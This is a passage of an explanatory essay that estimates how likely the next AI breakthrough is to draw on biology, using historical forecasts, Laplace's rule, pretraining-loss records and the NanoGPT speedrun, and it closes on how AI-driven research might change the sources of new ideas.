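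Santangelo's group at the US National Institutes of Health made the boldest claim, reporting that past breakthroughs had left a recognisable pattern in the citation network years before anybody announced them. The pattern is a new cluster that forms when researchers begin to cite certain earlier papers together. The value of such a warning to a funder depends on how often it is false. It also works only after researchers have started to gather around a topic, so it could not reveal an unexpected source much in advance. The same pattern may not occur in computing, where much important work appears at conferences.

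Luo's group gave language models two versions of an abstract from a neuroscience journal, identical except that one had an altered result. The models beat human experts at choosing the real one. Wen's group trained a language model to predict which of two AI methods would perform better, and let it look up papers. On a smaller set of language-processing ideas, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts. Models without this training did no better than guessing.

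These systems could help a laboratory decide what to test first. But in both studies somebody had already thought of the experiment, and the system only had to predict the result. MacIntyre's forecaster was trying to predict the wheel before anyone had thought of it.

None of the five methods predicts which field the next big idea will come from. Krenn's comes closest, since researchers could label each concept by discipline and count the predicted links between neuroscience and AI. A funder could use that count to judge how much contact to expect between the two fields, but not whether the contact would lead to anything important.

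### Old forecasts about brains and computers

A forecast is easiest to score if it includes a probability and a deadline. The standard measure is

score = (p − x)²

where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. People who predict that biology will transform computing almost never give a probability, so any verdict on their forecasts involves some judgement.

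The National Research Council's *Biological Inspiration for Computing* (2005), a chapter of the report that supplied the four grades of borrowing, concluded that "the jury is still out" on biology's value for computing. The committee expected biology to help mainly with specific, poorly understood problems, at least in the short term. It gave good reasons why organisms can be hard to copy. An animal has to feed, move and reproduce, so its design is a compromise and not the best solution to any one problem. That design also includes leftovers from the animal's evolutionary history, which can hide the principles engineers are looking for.

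The committee was right about the short term. It listed neural networks, evolutionary computation and muscle-like polymers together as mechanisms borrowed from biology. Within ten years neural networks had become far more important than the other two, but mostly because of faster processors and more data, so the committee was not wrong to doubt what new biology would add. It also suggested that a machine could copy the way the brain attends to part of a large visual scene. Attention later became central to AI, but through work on translation.

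One of its less prominent points, that biology can supply computing with problems as well as solutions, has held up better. IBM used protein folding to motivate its BlueGene/L supercomputer, and much of modern statistics, including Francis Galton's regression and Ronald Fisher's analysis of variance, began with questions about heredity and variation. DeepMind's AlphaFold later used attention to predict the shapes of proteins. A funder who pays AI researchers to work on biological problems might therefore get new methods without anybody copying an organism.

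In February 2012, for the centenary of Turing's birth, *Nature* asked four researchers whether the brain was a good model for machine intelligence. Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, recommended studying the brain's algorithms. The biologist Dennis Bray thought imitating a brain would require paying much more attention to the chemistry inside its cells. Rodney Brooks warned that comparing brains with computers could mislead researchers. Amnon Shashua, a co-founder of the driving-technology company Mobileye, expected computing speed to outweigh the brain's advantages.

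Eight months later, a convolutional network running on two graphics cards won the image recognition contest. Shashua's emphasis on speed fits the following decade best. Hassabis has a mixed record, because neuroscience encouraged some of DeepMind's early work but contributed little to the design of later language models. Cell chemistry has contributed nothing obvious to leading systems so far. Brooks's warning was sensible, but it can't be scored as a prediction.

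The Human Brain Project is the clearest failure. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said it was possible to build a working model of the human brain within ten years. The European Union began funding the project in 2013, with an expected budget of about €1 billion. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists protested its aims and management, and its leadership changed. The project had spent about €600 million by the time it ended in 2023. It produced useful brain atlases and shared software, and supported two large neuromorphic machines, but it never simulated a human brain, and no large part of computing depends on its results.

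Neuroscientists have also struggled to forecast their own field. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) revisited a collection of essays published in November 2014, whose authors had asked readers to check it ten years later. Many of the essayists were planning or running the projects they described. Mineault concluded, among other things, that the best way to predict the future is to invent it and that people are very bad at predicting exponential technology.

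Mineault also found that neuroscientists who set out to build new tools were often right that a capability would be valuable, even when their proposed method didn't work. People who now expect brain research to advance AI may likewise be right that AI needs to learn from less data, for example, even if brain research doesn't show how.

### A rough probability

The sixteen breakthroughs counted earlier can provide a rough forecast. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance that something will happen again after it has happened k times in n cases:

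probability = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, which keeps a short record from producing a forecast of 0% or 100%. Each range below has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, if the rule's assumptions are right.

| What counts as coming from biology | Estimate from all 16 cases | Range | Estimate from the 5 since 2000 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
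| Any inspiration for the new idea itself | 61% | 38–82% | 29% | 4–64% |
| A specific mechanism | 33% | 14–56% | 14% | 0–46% |
| A specific mechanism that would have taken decades longer without biology | At most 17% | 4–36% | 14% | 0–46% |

The table leaves out the most generous rule, which also counts inspiration inherited from earlier neural networks.

The choice of column greatly affects the estimate. The whole record probably overstates biology's chances now, because it includes decades when AI had few results of its own to build on. The cases since 2000 are more relevant, but there are only five, which is too few to learn much from. None of them used a specific biological mechanism, so the 14% is above zero only because of Laplace's starting assumption. Another common starting assumption, proposed by Harold Jeffreys, adds half a case to each side instead of a whole one and gives 8%.

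The grades are uncertain too. If the convolutional network were graded a loose analogy, the 33% would fall to 28%. Adding the five breakthroughs that the original list left out, such as compilers and public-key cryptography, would instead lower the 33% to 26%.

A reasonable compromise is that the next breakthrough has about a 45% chance of drawing some inspiration from biology, a 20% chance of using a specific biological mechanism, and perhaps a 10% chance of using one that engineers would not otherwise have found for decades. These figures are judgements, and doubling or halving the last two would also be defensible.

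Future breakthroughs will not settle the matter soon. Estimating the share of specific mechanisms to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 breakthroughs, and the list has only sixteen. Those came roughly once every five years, so the other 64 would take over 300 years. This assumes that the rate stays the same, which it probably won't.

A low chance for the next breakthrough is compatible with a good chance for one of the next few. If each has a 20% chance of using a biological mechanism, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the next five does is

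1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

A patient funder could therefore back biology without believing it will supply the next breakthrough. But AI research itself produced three of the five breakthroughs since 2000, so it is a better guess for the source of the next one than biology or any other outside field.

### When AI does the research

All these estimates assume the future will resemble the past, when people had the ideas. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in the algorithms for training models could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

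Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a record of how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure is called loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. If p is 0.5 every time, the loss L is about 0.69. Perplexity is e^L, which in this case is 2, so the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

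The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as in the formula above, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

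Such an acceleration might occur if AI had begun to produce important ideas, but it could also have more ordinary causes. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Human research and a backlog of unused computing power could therefore account for the jump. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely right, but thinks any alternative should have to explain the jump better.

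Part of the acceleration could also come from how it was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. The blog's author doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits having little test data. Some of the older models also divided text into tokens differently, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for that.

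Neither OpenAI's record nor METR's analysis of it can show where the new ideas came from, because the record has only one number per model. A better network design, cleaner data, a larger computer and a repaired bug can all lower that number, and the idea for any of the first three could have come from a person, an AI system or a neuroscience paper.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han separated some of these causes. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models using different combinations of the two, and measured how much computation each needed to do equally well on a set of fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of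 AI progress* also suggests that most progress in AI software may come from better data and a few changes that help more as models grow.

If the same is true of the largest models, much of AI's recent progress came from collecting and filtering text, not from ideas that can be traced to a particular field. But a few changes that matter more at large scale could still be breakthroughs, and these would be hard to find by studying small models.

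Pretraining loss also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica gives their scores on a general measure of capability as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) made the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss record in reply to Pachocki. A breakthrough in reinforcement learning, the method most clearly borrowed from animal psychology, might therefore hardly show up in these records.

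### Where would an AI researcher get its ideas?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a small example of where ideas come from when they are shared openly. Competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. Techniques taken directly from existing papers and software made training 6.7 times as fast. Adaptations of older techniques multiplied that speed by 3.0, and new inventions multiplied it by a further 1.6.

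The best-known invention was Muon, a method for adjusting weights that uses an established numerical procedure for matrices. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, later adopted it. Only four of the records are credited to an AI agent, always jointly with a person, and all four were fairly modest improvements, such as a more efficient way to use memory. But the newest models could do much better than the agents of early 2026.

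AI systems that do research could reduce biology's share of breakthroughs even if they drew on biology more. As an invented example, suppose one breakthrough in five now comes from biology, and AI then doubles the rate of breakthroughs from biology but increases the rate from everywhere else tenfold. Biology would then supply 2 of every 42 breakthroughs, or about 5%. Something like this seems likely early on, because an AI system can test a change to a training program and score it automatically within minutes, as AlphaEvolve does, while an experiment on living neurons may take months.

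The opposite could also happen. A model can be trained on far more neuroscience than any engineer could read, and it may find useful similarities that people miss, such as the one between the general and the tumour that the students failed to see. If AI makes testing easy enough, researchers could also try thousands of old biological ideas that nobody has had time for. Popper's argument applies to machines as well as people, so even a very capable system could not predict which of these ideas it would end up using.

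It may become harder to say where an idea came from. A language model learns from papers in every field, and its account of how it got an idea could be as unreliable as a human inventor's. However, automated systems can keep a complete record of what they tried, including the failures that historians can't count. A laboratory could label each proposal by its source field and find out how often proposals from biology succeed.

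The counterfactual test could even become an experiment. Two copies of the same AI system would work on the same problems, one trained with neuroscience papers and the other without them. Removing all neuroscience from the training data would be difficult because AI textbooks contain so much of it, and training two large models would be expensive. A smaller experiment could train both copies the same way and let only one search the neuroscience literature. That would test whether recent brain research helps, which is what a funder most needs to know.
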